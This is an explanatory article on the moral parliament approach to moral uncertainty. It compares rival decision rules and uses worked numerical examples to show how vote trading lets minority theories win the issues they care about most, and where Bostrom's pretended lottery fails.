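# The moral parliament model and vote trading by minority views

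## Moral uncertainty and the proposal of an imaginary parliament

The moral parliament is a method for deciding how to act when one does not know which moral theory is right. Nick Bostrom proposed it and developed it with fellow philosopher Toby Ord. Someone using the method imagines that each moral theory she takes seriously sends delegates to a parliament, in proportion to the probability she gives that the theory is right. The delegates bargain, trade votes and then vote, and she does whatever the parliament decides. Because delegates can trade votes across issues, a theory with few delegates may still prevail on the questions that matter most according to that theory.

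Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about morality itself rather than about the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who can spend £20 on a pleasant meal out or on four treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice may know every relevant fact about the nets and still not know whether she has to give up the meal, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

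Catholic theologians debated a version of this problem in the seventeenth century. The Jansenists held that one should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while the Jesuits allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. The question began to re-emerge only toward the end of the twentieth century, according to *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a 2024 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Christian Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and William MacAskill.

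Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that moral uncertainty poses a problem to solve. They argue that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever she believes about morality. Harman thinks that ignorance of basic moral principles does not excuse wrongdoing, as it would if a person's moral beliefs determined what she ought to do. The usual reply is that people cannot look up the true principles and still have to act on something. Anyone who uses the moral parliament or one of its rivals already accepts that reply.

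### Three rival rules and one case

Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a set of lecture slides, gives a case small enough to carry through all the proposals. A person has 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable to abstaining. She has 10% credence that eating meat is seriously wrong. Should she eat it? (Call these the permissive view and the strict view.)

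The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to act on the theory in which one has the highest credence. If the permissive view is a single theory, the person eats the meat. The rule is convenient because she never has to weigh a gain on one theory against a loss on another.

However, the answer depends on how she counts theories. Her 90% is credence that eating meat is permissible, a verdict many theories could share. Suppose it is divided evenly among ten theories that all permit eating meat but disagree about, say, promises or taxation. Each then has 9%, so the strict view, at 10%, becomes her favourite theory. Under the rule she must now abstain, although she is as confident as before that eating meat is fine. Newberry and Ord (2021) make this point with the same arithmetic in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, comparing ten varieties of utilitarianism with egoism.

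Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, proposed counting two theories as one if the person is certain she will never face a situation where their prescriptions differ. This removes the arbitrariness in how theories are counted, but it leaves nearly every theory with a tiny share of the person's credence. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and divides the other 98% equally among 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The versions differ only in the exact weighting, which matters only in very rare cases. Under My Favourite Theory, Tracy should follow utilitarianism, even in a choice where she is 98% sure that doing so is wrong. Gustafsson gave up the rule in 2022 because it can lead a person through a sequence of choices that is worse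 in expectation, on every theory she has any credence in, than another sequence open to her.

Under My Favourite Option, the person chooses whichever option is most likely to be permissible, regardless of which theories permit it. This avoids the counting problem. However finely she divides the permissive view, her credences in its versions still add up to 90%, so she eats the meat. The rule cannot differ from My Favourite Theory when there are only two theories and two options, but Newberry and Ord give a case in which it does. Kira is choosing dinner and divides her credence among four views. Three are forms of utilitarianism. Human Welfare counts only humans; Vertebrate Welfare counts many animals, including pigs but not clams; and Animal Welfare counts all animals. The fourth, No Pork, forbids eating pork and has no other rule about dinner.

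| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

Under My Favourite Theory, Kira eats the pork pie because Human Welfare has the most credence. Under My Favourite Option, she eats the linguine because it has a 50% chance of being permissible, compared with 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry.

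Both rules ignore the stakes, meaning how much the decision matters on each view. On Human Welfare, very little depends on Kira's dinner beyond her enjoyment of it. On the two animal-welfare views, some of the dishes involve the mistreatment and slaughter of creatures that count morally, and on No Pork, the pie breaks an absolute prohibition. In the meat case, a person using either rule would go on eating meat even if the strict view changed from "seriously wrong" to "as bad as murder". Both rules also prevent hedging. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters and must choose among three treatments. Two are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and the third is slightly wrong on both. The third looks like the sensible choice, but both rules exclude it because it has no chance of being permissible.

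A list of permitted options doesn't show how much is at stake. The third rule, Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness, therefore uses choiceworthiness, a number for how good an option is according to one moral theory. The person multiplies each theory's number for an option by her credence in that theory, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose that eating meat is 1 unit better than abstaining on the permissive view and 100 units worse on the strict view. The expected advantage of eating is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1, so she abstains. She would abstain whenever the loss on the strict view is more than nine times the gain on the permissive one. Greaves gives the verdict as "(Probably) refrain", and the "probably" is warranted because the case as she states it contains no numbers. For Kira, Newberry and Ord think the likely result is the lentil curry.

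The main argument for this rule is that it treats moral uncertainty the way decision theorists already treat uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is certain that she should not eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it could be extremely important for Sophie to find out which kind she has before deciding what to eat, which seems bizarre. They also answer the objection that moral truths, unlike the weather, are not a matter of chance. Whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is not a matter of chance either, yet someone who doesn't know the digit could sensibly pay ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is.

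Two objections to this approach did the most to motivate a parliament. One concerns intertheoretic comparison, which means comparing the size of a gain or loss under one theory with its size under another. The 1 and the 100 above are stipulated. Each theory may settle how its own gains and losses compare with one another, but not the unit that measures them. If we divide all the strict view's numbers by 20, its rankings and ratios stay the same, but the loss becomes 5, the expected advantage of eating becomes 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the person eats the meat. One of several proposals for fixing the unit is to scale the theories so that their choiceworthiness numbers have equal variance over all possible options. But there are infinitely many possible options, so the variance depends on how one weights them, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, there is no obviously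 principled way to choose the weights.

The other complaint is fanaticism, in which a very improbable theory can determine what a person does because its stakes are enormous. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any animal, even the smallest insect and even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Someone who gives this theory a credence of one in a million must still arrange her life around not stepping on ants if its stakes are more than about a million times those of all the other theories.

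Defenders of the rule answer that critics often apply it too crudely. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) argued that philosophers had drawn practical lessons from moral uncertainty too simplistically. In the 2020 book, he and his co-authors examine Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give away a large part of their income. They roughly estimate that giving is the appropriate choice for someone with at least 10% credence in Singer's conclusion, and perhaps not for someone with less than 1%. This is a fair answer when the stakes are of ordinary size, but not when a theory's stakes have no upper limit, because a large enough stake can make up for any credence above zero, however low.

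### Bostrom's proposal

Bostrom (2009) began from the same difficulties in *Moral uncertainty*, a post of 1 January on the blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that one cannot simply apply expected utility theory to moral uncertainty, because many moral theories deny that one should always maximise expected utility. Even theories that rank acts purely by their results are hard to combine. Creating a happy person who is less happy than everyone else might add 5 units to total happiness but lower the average by 2. It is not clear what someone should do if she gives part of her credence to maximising the total and the rest to maximising the average. Bostrom said that he and Ord had arguments against a few possible solutions and had some tricks that worked in special cases, but that the parliament was otherwise the best they had.

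The procedure starts from a set of mutually exclusive moral theories, each with a probability. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues, the parliament votes, and the person acts on the result. In the meat case, a parliament of a hundred would have ninety delegates for the permissive view and ten for the strict one.

Under ordinary majority voting, ten delegates in a hundred would have no influence if the other ninety voted together, because the ninety could win every vote without them and would have no reason to offer them anything. Bostrom therefore added what he called an extra trick. The delegates believe that the parliament chooses by lottery, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Ten votes then seem to carry a one-in-ten chance of winning, which gives the other side a reason to bargain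 for them. Without the delegates' knowledge, the parliament actually always takes the option with the most votes. Bostrom argued that the belief in a lottery removes the artificial 50% threshold that would otherwise give a majority bloc absolute power, while taking the most popular option spares the person the drawbacks of actually acting at random. Critics have questioned whether these two parts of the proposal are compatible.

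Bostrom gave the example of someone who assigns 10% probability to total utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the greatest total happiness, and 90% to moral egoism, on which each person ought to pursue her own interest. He chose the figures "just to illustrate the principle". This parliament would mostly decide in favour of egoism but would make concessions on the issues that matter most to utilitarianism. The person might give part of her income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and otherwise live completely selfishly. Neither My Favourite Theory nor My Favourite Option allows this compromise, since egoism, at 90%, wins every decision. Bostrom thought there might be wisdom in a model that avoids the "dangerous and unstable extremism" of letting one's current favourite theory dictate everything, but still allows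 unusual strategies with large effects if they do not infringe too much on what other major theories treat as central.

The egoist's donation depends on there being more than one thing to decide, and the strict view on meat likewise does better only when the parliament has other decisions to make. If the parliament is deciding only the meat question, and eating and abstaining are the only options, the ten delegates have nothing to give up in exchange for votes. The ninety mildly prefer eating, so they win the vote ninety to ten and the person eats the meat, just as she would under My Favourite Option.

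Bostrom called the model a metaphor that he and Ord did not think was literally and exactly correct. He said it was "a bit under-determined" and asked readers for improvements. A later post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, reproduces a longer list of gaps from the model's proposers. They wanted to ban blackmail among delegates but had not fully specified the rule, and they had not defined how the parliament sets its agenda.

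The idea is somewhat older than the post. Newberry and Ord date it to 2006 and say that nobody had set it down in a formal context before their own 2021 report. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had already modelled bargaining between moral theories mathematically in a 2019 draft, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, which the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* published in 2024. However, their model has no delegates and no vote, so the 2021 report is the first formal statement of the parliament itself.

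Newberry and Ord define an option as appropriate for a person if and only if her moral parliament endorses it. "Appropriate" is a technical term for what a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs and options would choose. Like the rival rules, their approach takes the options and credences as given. If the credences are not whole percentages, they enlarge the parliament until every theory has a whole number of delegates.

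Newberry and Ord then return to the standard objections. Delegates vote as individuals, so it makes no difference whether ninety of them represent one utilitarianism or nine represent each of ten varieties that agree on the issue at hand. Nobody has to compare units across theories, because the size of each delegation depends on credence alone. For the same reason, the insect theory gets one delegate in a million however bad an ant's death is supposed to be, though Newberry and Ord say only that the parliament is "arguably less vulnerable" to fanaticism and to the comparison problem. They call it only "somewhat sensitive" to stakes, but more so when the delegates can bargain over several decisions at once.

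Their proposal is still a family of methods that differ in how the delegates vote and which motions they consider. They tentatively prefer a version of Bostrom's pretended lottery. They admit that a complete and acceptable specification may be roughly as hard to find as a solution to the problem of ideal government.

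## How a minority view can win the issue it cares about most

The delegates bargain in the belief that each vote adds to an option's chance of winning, a rule that Newberry and Ord call proportional chances voting. The parliament's rules are incomplete, but this pretended lottery is definite enough to check Bostrom's prediction about small delegations with arithmetic.

The ten-decision example below and the formulas drawn from it are illustrative. Neither Bostrom nor Newberry and Ord worked out a trade in numbers.

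### Ten decisions

Suppose the person in the meat case, who has ninety permissive delegates and ten strict ones, also has nine other decisions to make, and the two views disagree about all of them. The strict delegates value getting their way on meat at 100 and on each other decision at 1. The permissive delegates value getting their way on meat at 1 and on each other decision at 10. Losing a decision is worth zero to either side. Each side's total is the sum of its values, which assumes that the outcome of one decision doesn't change what is at stake in another.

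If every delegate votes for their own side, the strict view has a 10% chance of winning each decision, so its expected total is 0.1 × (100 + 9) = 10.9. The permissive view has a 90% chance each time, so its expected total is 0.9 × (1 + 90) = 81.9.

The strict delegates now offer to vote with the permissive delegates on all nine other decisions if the permissive delegates vote to abstain from meat. If both sides keep their word, every vote is unanimous, so nothing is left to chance. The strict total rises to 100 and the permissive total to 90. The person stops eating meat although she is 90% sure that eating it is fine.

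The ninety permissive delegates also gain from the trade. When the other ten vote against them on an ordinary decision, they have a 10% chance of losing something they value at 10, which is an expected loss of 1. Over nine decisions, the expected loss is 9. The trade spares them that loss, and in return they give up meat, which had an expected value to them of only 0.9, so they come out ahead by 8.1.

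The strict delegates are giving up more than they need to. Their votes on one ordinary decision are worth 1 to the permissive side, more than the 0.9 that meat is worth to it. They could therefore win the meat vote by giving up one decision and go on contesting the other eight.

| | Strict view's expected total | Permissive view's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 10.9 | 81.9 |
| Strict delegates give up all nine other decisions | 100 | 90 |
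| Strict delegates give up one other decision | 100.8 | 82 |

### How much the majority will concede

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let p be the minority's share of the delegates. Let v be the value the majority puts on the issue the minority wants to win, and V the value it puts on all the other disputed issues together. Without a trade, the majority can expect (1 − p)(v + V). In a full swap it concedes the contested issue entirely and wins all the others, which gives it V. It does at least as well from the swap if

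V ≥ (1 − p)(v + V).

Subtracting (1 − p)V from both sides leaves pV ≥ (1 − p)v. The left side is what the majority gains by removing the minority's chance of winning the other issues, and the right side is what it gives up on the contested one. Dividing through by V and by 1 − p gives

v/V ≤ p/(1 − p).

Let w be the value the minority places on the contested issue and W the value it places on the rest. The swap changes the minority's expected total from p(w + W) to w, which is a gain if (1 − p)w > pW. In the example, v/V is 1/90, well under the limit of 1/9. For the strict delegates, (1 − p)w is 0.9 × 100 = 90 and pW is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so both sides gain from the swap.

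Under the limit p/(1 − p), a minority with 10% of the delegates can win an issue outright if the majority values that issue no more than 1/9 as much as everything else in dispute. The limit falls to 1/99 for a minority with 1% of the delegates and rises to 1/3 for one with 25%.

Bostrom did not say how large the donation in his example would be, but this also suggests a rough size. By this formula, the egoist delegates, who hold 90% of the parliament, would accept a donation that mattered to them up to a ninth as much as everything else the two theories disagree about. That could be a large sum, because a utilitarian and an egoist disagree about most of what a person does with her time and money.

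### When the majority cares more

Suppose instead that the permissive delegates value meat at 20, twice as much as any other single decision, and nothing else changes. Without a trade they expect 0.9 × (20 + 90) = 99. A full swap would leave them with 90, so they refuse it. The ratio v/V is now 2/9, double the limit.

The strict delegates can still trade for some of the votes on meat. Giving the permissive side their ten votes on the nine other decisions raises its expected total by 0.1 × 90 = 9. Each permissive delegate who switches sides on meat lowers the permissive side's chance of winning that vote by one percentage point, which lowers its expected total by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. The permissive side can therefore trade away 9 / 0.2 = 45 votes on meat and be exactly as well off as before, with 0.45 × 20 + 90 = 99. The strict side then has 10 + 45 = 55 votes on meat and an expected total of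 55, about five times what it had without a deal.

The permissive side would give at most 45 delegates' votes on meat. The strict delegates would settle for far fewer, because they lose only 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 by giving up the nine other decisions, while a single extra vote on meat is worth 1 to them. The table shows some possible deals. In every row except the first, the strict delegates give up all nine other decisions.

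| Permissive delegates who switch on meat | Strict view's expected total | Permissive view's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| None (no deal) | 10.9 | 99 |
| 1 | 11 | 107.8 |
| 20 | 30 | 104 |
| 41 | 51 | 99.8 |
| 45 | 55 | 99 |
| 90 (full swap) | 100 | 90 |

The number of delegates who switch can fall anywhere between the two sides' limits, from 1 to 45. Newberry and Ord describe a period of negotiation before the vote but give no rule for where in that range the delegates settle. The number matters to the person because she takes the option with the most votes, so she abstains from meat only if at least 41 delegates switch. If the permissive delegates valued meat at 30, only 30 would switch even at their break-even point, and the strict view would lose on meat with 40 votes after giving up everything else.

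In general, let x be the share of the parliament's votes that the minority gains on the contested issue in return for giving up its votes on all the others. The minority is better off if x is greater than pW/w, and the majority is no worse off if x is at most pV/v. Both conditions can hold whenever W/w is smaller than V/v, that is, whenever the minority cares more about the contested issue, relative to the rest, than the majority does. The share p multiplies both limits, so it doesn't affect whether the two sides have anything to trade (although a real parliament can't move less than one whole delegate). But it does affect how much of the vote the minority can get on the contested issue, which is at most p + pV/v, or 55% here.

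### What the minority needs

These results depend heavily on the delegates' belief that a lottery decides each issue. With a hundred delegates, each vote adds one percentage point to a side's chance of winning, however lopsided the count, so a vote always has value to some delegate. Under ordinary majority rule, the permissive side would win all ten decisions, for a total of 91, and the strict side would get nothing.

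One contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* said that under majority rule, every vote is valuable when a single vote could change the result, but as soon as one changes hands, the trading value of every vote drops to zero. When 90% of the votes are united, the result is nowhere near that point, so the trading value starts at zero and stays there.

Majority rule does give a small delegation some power if the rest of the parliament is split. Suppose the ninety permissive delegates belong to two blocs of 45 that agree about meat but oppose each other on the nine other decisions. The strict delegates' ten votes then decide all nine. They can offer those votes to whichever bloc will vote to abstain from meat, and together the 55 delegates win all ten decisions. If each bloc values meat at 1 and the other decisions at 10 each, the bloc that makes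 the deal gives up 1 and gains 90. The other bloc would like the same deal, so the two compete for the strict delegates' support. With the same 10% of the delegates, the strict view may get nothing or win its most important issue, depending on how much the other theories disagree. If a person has 10% credence that eating meat is wrong, her conclusion about meat seemingly shouldn't depend on whether her other theories disagree about, say, taxation.

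The minority also needs something to give up. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops a version of the idea based on a market instead of a parliament. When a person must choose between separate options, a lottery picks which theory's representative decides. Each representative's chance of winning equals the person's credence in that theory, and the representatives can make contracts before the draw. In one case with the same 90–10 split, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless the person pushes a man into its path. She has 10% credence in a theory that tells her to push him and 90% in a theory that forbids it. One representative wants only to raise the chance of pushing and the other wants only to lower it, so no contract could benefit both.

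A second decision helps the strict view only if the two views disagree about it. Suppose the strict view disagreed with the permissive view about meat but agreed with it about the other nine decisions. Its ten delegates would already be voting with the permissive side on those nine, so they would have no votes to trade, and their chance of winning on meat would stay at 10%. Oddly, a view that departs from the majority on one point has less bargaining power than an equally probable view that departs from it on everything, and delegates who understand this have a motive to exaggerate their disagreements.

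A compromise option can sometimes let delegates bargain without a second decision on which to trade votes. Newberry and Ord think that Kira's parliament would most plausibly choose the lentil curry for her dinner. Few delegates would put it first, but none strongly objects to it. The ten delegates for Animal Welfare would bargain to keep the others from voting for clams, and everyone except the Human Welfare delegates would bargain against the pork pie.

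Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a case in which the majority view is indifferent. A man could spend his savings on his dream car or donate them and save a child's life. He is confident in a common-sense morality that permits both, but he has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must donate. The common-sense representative has no preference about the money, so Singer's representative has nothing to offer him in a trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that the man may donate either everything or only the share matching his credence in Singer's view, and they count this freedom as an advantage of the theory.

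The freedom to choose either option looks fragile once the parliament is also deciding other issues. A majority that merely permits both options has v = 0 in the formula, so it will concede the issue in return for any help on something it does care about. Singer's representative could then secure the whole donation by offering very little help on other issues. A demanding view with few delegates does especially well against a tolerant majority, because the majority gives up nothing it values by agreeing.

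Finally, the two sides need different priorities. If both valued meat at 100 and each of the other decisions at 1, the strict delegates could offer only 0.9 for each vote, and the permissive side would lose 1 by giving it up, so there would be no deal. Trade is easy when priorities differ sharply, as in an example from Greaves. A person with 50% credence in a utilitarian theory and 50% in a common-sense one must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving money to the local needy and giving it to reduce existential risk. On Greaves's figures, the utilitarian theory loses 19 points if the money goes to the local needy and only 1 if she lets the two die. The common-sense theory loses 19 points if she kills and only 1 if the money goes to reducing existential risk.

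With equal shares, the limit p/(1 − p) is 1. Each theory concedes an issue worth 1/19 of the one it wins, which is well below the limit, so the swap goes through. The person lets the two die and gives the money to reducing existential risk. Greaves reaches this result with a bargaining formula that has no delegates or votes. If the person settled the two choices separately, neither theory would have anything to trade.

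### Stakes without a common scale

Under Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness, dividing the strict view's numbers by 20 led the person back to eating meat. In the parliament, the same division doesn't change the outcome. The strict delegates would value meat at 5 and each of the other decisions at 0.05. They would still want the full swap, because it would give them 5, while they would expect 0.545 without a trade. The permissive delegates' decision wouldn't change either, because it depends on comparing v with V, which are both their own numbers. Kaczmarek and colleagues show that in their model, too, multiplying one theory's numbers by ten doesn't change the outcome the representatives agree on.

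The parliament can respond to stakes without comparing them across theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain this by distinguishing two senses in which a decision can have higher stakes for one theory than for another. In the intertheoretic sense, the gain or loss is larger for the first theory on a common scale. In the intratheoretic sense, the decision is more important to the first theory, relative to a typical decision, than it is to the second. Vote trading responds only to stakes in the intratheoretic sense. That is enough for the strict view to win on meat in the ten-decision example, where meat matters a hundred times as much as any other decision to the strict view but only a tenth as much to the permissive view.

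The drawback of doing without a common scale is that a theory can't gain power overall by placing higher values on the decisions. Suppose the strict view regarded all ten decisions as equally grave and valued each at 100. Its expected total without a trade would be 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, the same as if it gave up nine decisions to win one. It could still gain from a smaller trade, such as giving up its votes on one decision in return for victory on another, but it would have the same ten votes to offer on each decision. Newberry and Ord likewise say that a theory cannot get more sway overall by treating more situations as having high stakes.

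Raising the stakes of a single issue doesn't help either. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* wrote that each faction's power is capped, so a faction with an extreme opinion on one issue can express it only by becoming more willing to trade other things away. If the strict delegates valued abstaining from meat at a million instead of 100, they would accept worse terms but gain no more votes. What they offer in return is worth pV to the majority, which depends on the size of their delegation and how much the majority cares about the other decisions.

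This limits fanaticism. The theory about killing insects, which has a credence of one in a million, can win an issue outright only if, according to the other theories, that issue matters about a millionth as much as everything else in dispute, or less. Vote trading might lead her to step around an ant she has already noticed, but it could not lead her to stay indoors all summer, because that would sacrifice far more than a millionth of what matters according to the other theories.

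## Which voting rule the parliament should use

The strict delegates could trade for the meat vote only because they believed that a lottery would decide it. Under most other voting rules, they would have had nothing worth trading. Newberry and Ord consider several rules and point out that each rival method for moral uncertainty can be described as a parliament with its own rule. My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the party with the most delegates has absolute power. My Favourite Option is approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option they find acceptable and the option with the most approvals wins. Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness is range voting, in which delegates give every option a score and the highest total wins. The last two matches hold only if the delegates neither make deals nor vote strategically.

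Newberry and Ord grant that a critic could see this as a problem. If every method is a kind of parliament, telling someone to consult her parliament gives her very little guidance, and most of the advice has to come from the voting rule.

### Kira's dinner

Kira's case is a useful test because it has three options, none with majority support. Of her 100 delegates, 40 want the pork pie (Human Welfare), 30 the linguine (Vertebrate Welfare) and 10 the lentil curry (Animal Welfare). The other 20 (No Pork) would accept either the linguine or the curry.

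Under plurality voting, each delegate casts one vote and the option with the most votes wins. The result depends on the No Pork delegates, who have no reason to prefer either of the two dishes they accept. If all 20 vote for the linguine, it wins with 50 votes. If all 20 vote for the curry, the pie wins with 40 votes to 30 each for the linguine and the curry, although the other 60 delegates think the pie is wrong. Approval voting avoids this because the No Pork delegates can approve both dishes. The linguine then gets 50 approvals, the pie 40 and the curry 30. But the Vertebrate Welfare delegates still cannot express that the curry is almost as good as the linguine and the pie far worse.

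Range voting lets delegates express how strongly they prefer each option. Newberry and Ord give no scores, so the scores here are illustrative, with all delegates giving their best option 1 and their worst 0. The Human Welfare delegates, who care only about Kira's enjoyment, give the pie 1, the linguine 0.5 and the curry 0. The Vertebrate Welfare delegates give the linguine 1, the curry 0.9 and the pie 0. The Animal Welfare delegates give the curry 1 and the other dishes 0, and the No Pork delegates give the pie 0 and the other dishes 1. The linguine wins with 70 points.

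However, these scores give Kira's mild disappointment over a curry the same weight as the slaughter of a pig. If the delegates use a common scale that divides the Human Welfare scores by fifty, the linguine drops to 50.4 points and the curry wins with 57. As Newberry and Ord note, each way of comparing value across moral theories corresponds to a different restriction on the scores delegates may give.

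| Rule, without bargaining | Pork pie | Linguine | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, No Pork delegates vote for linguine | 40 | **50** | 10 |
| Plurality, No Pork delegates vote for curry | **40** | 30 | 30 |
| Approval voting | 40 | **50** | 30 |
| Range voting, each theory from 0 to 1 | 40 | **70** | 57 |
| Range voting, Human Welfare scores cut to a fiftieth | 0.8 | 50.4 | **57** |
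| Random dictator, No Pork delegates evenly split | 40% chance | 40% chance | 20% chance |

When there are only two options, as in the meat vote, the voting rules differ little. Plurality voting, approval voting (if delegates approve only what they prefer) and range voting from 0 to 1 all amount to counting delegates, and the strict delegates lose by 90 to 10. If delegates instead scored the options on a common scale, the strict delegates' 100 units would outweigh the permissive delegates' 1, but nothing would limit the scores and fanaticism would return.

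Another version of range voting gives each delegate one point to spread over the ten decisions, in proportion to how much each decision matters to them. The strict delegates put 100/109 of a point on meat and the permissive delegates put 1/91 on it. The strict side wins the meat decision by about 9.2 points to 1.0 and loses the other nine, which is the same result as a full swap without any trading. This method requires listing all the decisions in advance and requires delegates to report their values honestly.

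### The case for proportional chances voting

Under the random dictator rule, a lottery picks one delegate, who decides alone. Each view's chance of deciding equals its share of the delegates, so a majority can't shut a minority out. But the chosen delegate has no reason to compromise, and a minority's chance is the same on every decision, whether it cares about the decision or not.

Proportional chances voting is mathematically the same lottery. Newberry and Ord give it a separate name because their delegates negotiate before they vote, so the winning ballot may be for a compromise. They prefer this rule because it gives even a large majority a reason to look for options that others can accept.

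The parliament can choose a compromise that Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness rejects. Suppose a person has 70% credence in one theory and 30% in another. Option A scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, option B scores 0 and 1, and option C scores 0.6 on both. Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness selects A, which has an expected score of 0.7 against 0.6 for C. In the parliament, the 30 delegates for the second theory can offer to vote for C instead of B if some of the 70 delegates for the first theory switch from A to C. The deal leaves neither side worse off if between 20 and 45 of the 70 switch. C then gets between 50 and 75 votes and wins, unless the vote is tied at 50.

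The rule is less helpful if C scores 0.45 on both theories. The two theories' expected scores from a lottery between A and B always add up to 1, while their scores for C add up to 0.9, so any move toward C makes at least one side worse off. Newberry and Ord say that some versions of the parliament could recommend a compromise like C, which Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness never does. Their preferred version could not do so in a single decision, assuming the delegates maximise expected choiceworthiness according to their own theory.

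Kira's dinner shows a similar limit. Newberry and Ord expect her delegates to settle on the curry, but with the illustrative scores above, this happens only if the parliament has other decisions to make. If dinner is the only decision, the Animal Welfare delegates have nothing to offer, since they object equally to the linguine and the pie. The No Pork delegates can offer to abandon the curry, which the Human Welfare delegates like least. If ten No Pork delegates move from the curry to the linguine, up to ten Human Welfare delegates can move from the pie to the linguine without losing anything, and the linguine wins with up to 60 votes. If there are other decisions to trade, the curry can win. The Vertebrate Welfare delegates only slightly prefer the linguine to the curry, so a small favour on another decision could win their 30 votes and give the curry a majority.

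### Where the pretended lottery fails

The delegates bargain over chances, but the parliament chooses the option with the most votes. In the ten-decision example, the strict side could get at most 40 votes on meat if the permissive delegates valued meat at 30.

With 40 votes on meat, the strict delegates believe they have raised their expected total from 10.9 to 40. The parliament then counts 60 votes to 40, and the person eats the meat. The strict view has lost all ten decisions, as it would have under open majority rule. If the parliament had held the lottery, the person would have had a 40% chance of abstaining from meat.

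The break-even value is 22.5. The strict delegates' votes on the other nine decisions are worth 9 to the permissive side, so at that value the strict side can get 9 / 0.225 = 40 delegates to switch, which ties the vote at 50 each. Above it, the strict side can't win the vote with any deal the permissive side would accept. In the vote-trading notation, the minority can reach a majority only if p + pV/v is greater than 1/2, so v/V must be less than 2p/(1 − 2p). The limit is 1/4 for a minority with 10% of the delegates and 1/49 for one with 1%. Even below the limit, the minority may settle for too few votes to win, because the delegates don't know that the fifty-first vote matters more than the fiftieth.

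For the same reason, they don't know that they should concentrate their votes. Suppose the strict view cares equally about two decisions, each worth 16 to the permissive side, and gives up its votes on the other eight, each worth 10 to the permissive side. In exchange, it can get 50 permissive votes switched to its side. If all 50 are on one decision, the strict view has 60 votes there and wins it. If it gets 25 on each, it has 35 votes on both and loses both. Delegates who believe the lottery will decide the outcome see no difference between these two deals.

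The deception can also hurt the permissive side. When it values meat at 20 and 45 of its delegates switch, it believes that it still has a 45% chance of winning the meat vote and that its expected total is 99. In fact it is certain to lose the vote, so its total is 90. Newberry and Ord defend the deception by saying that the delegates are imaginary, so a theorist can stipulate that they never find out. But this doesn't explain why the person should act on a bargain that one side would have refused if it had known the real voting rule.

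A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes a different problem that arises when there are many options. Suppose eight theories have 11 delegates each and a ninth has 12. Each of the eight favours a different option, considers the other seven's favourites nearly as good, and considers the ninth theory's option, X, terrible. If the delegates expect a lottery, they give X a 12% chance however the other 88 vote, so those 88 have no reason to unite behind one option. They vote for eight different options, and X wins with 12 votes to 11 for each of the others. If the parliament has other decisions to make, the 88 might trade for some of X's votes, but they can't if this is the only decision.

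One reply is to limit each vote to two options, or to use approval voting whenever there are more. Either would defeat X, since all 88 delegates would oppose it together. But the meat vote already had only two options, and the strict delegates still traded for votes that had no effect. A choice like Kira's would also need a series of two-option votes, and the verdicts can form a cycle. Approval voting would need a new definition of the lottery. If an option's chance were its share of all approvals, delegates could make X less likely to win just by proposing more versions of the options they like.

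The delegates' beliefs would be true if the person actually held the lottery, but she would then sometimes do something that is wrong according to almost every theory she finds plausible. She could instead tell the delegates that the majority decides, but a small delegation facing a united majority would again have nothing to trade.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Another contributor to the same discussion argues that any parliamentary model involves voting and is therefore subject to Arrow's theorem. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) applies the theorem to moral theories and lists two conditions for a voting rule. If all theories prefer one option to another, the rule should not choose the second. If the rule chooses A over B, adding a new option should not make it choose B. By Arrow's theorem, the only deterministic rule that always meets both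 conditions is a dictatorship, in which one theory decides everything. Designers of voting rules usually give up one of the conditions where doing so causes least harm.

The plurality count breaks the second condition. In the example with eight similar options, X would lose 88 to 12 to one of them alone, but X wins when the other seven are added. Pretending to hold a lottery doesn't avoid the theorem, because the actual choice involves no chance.

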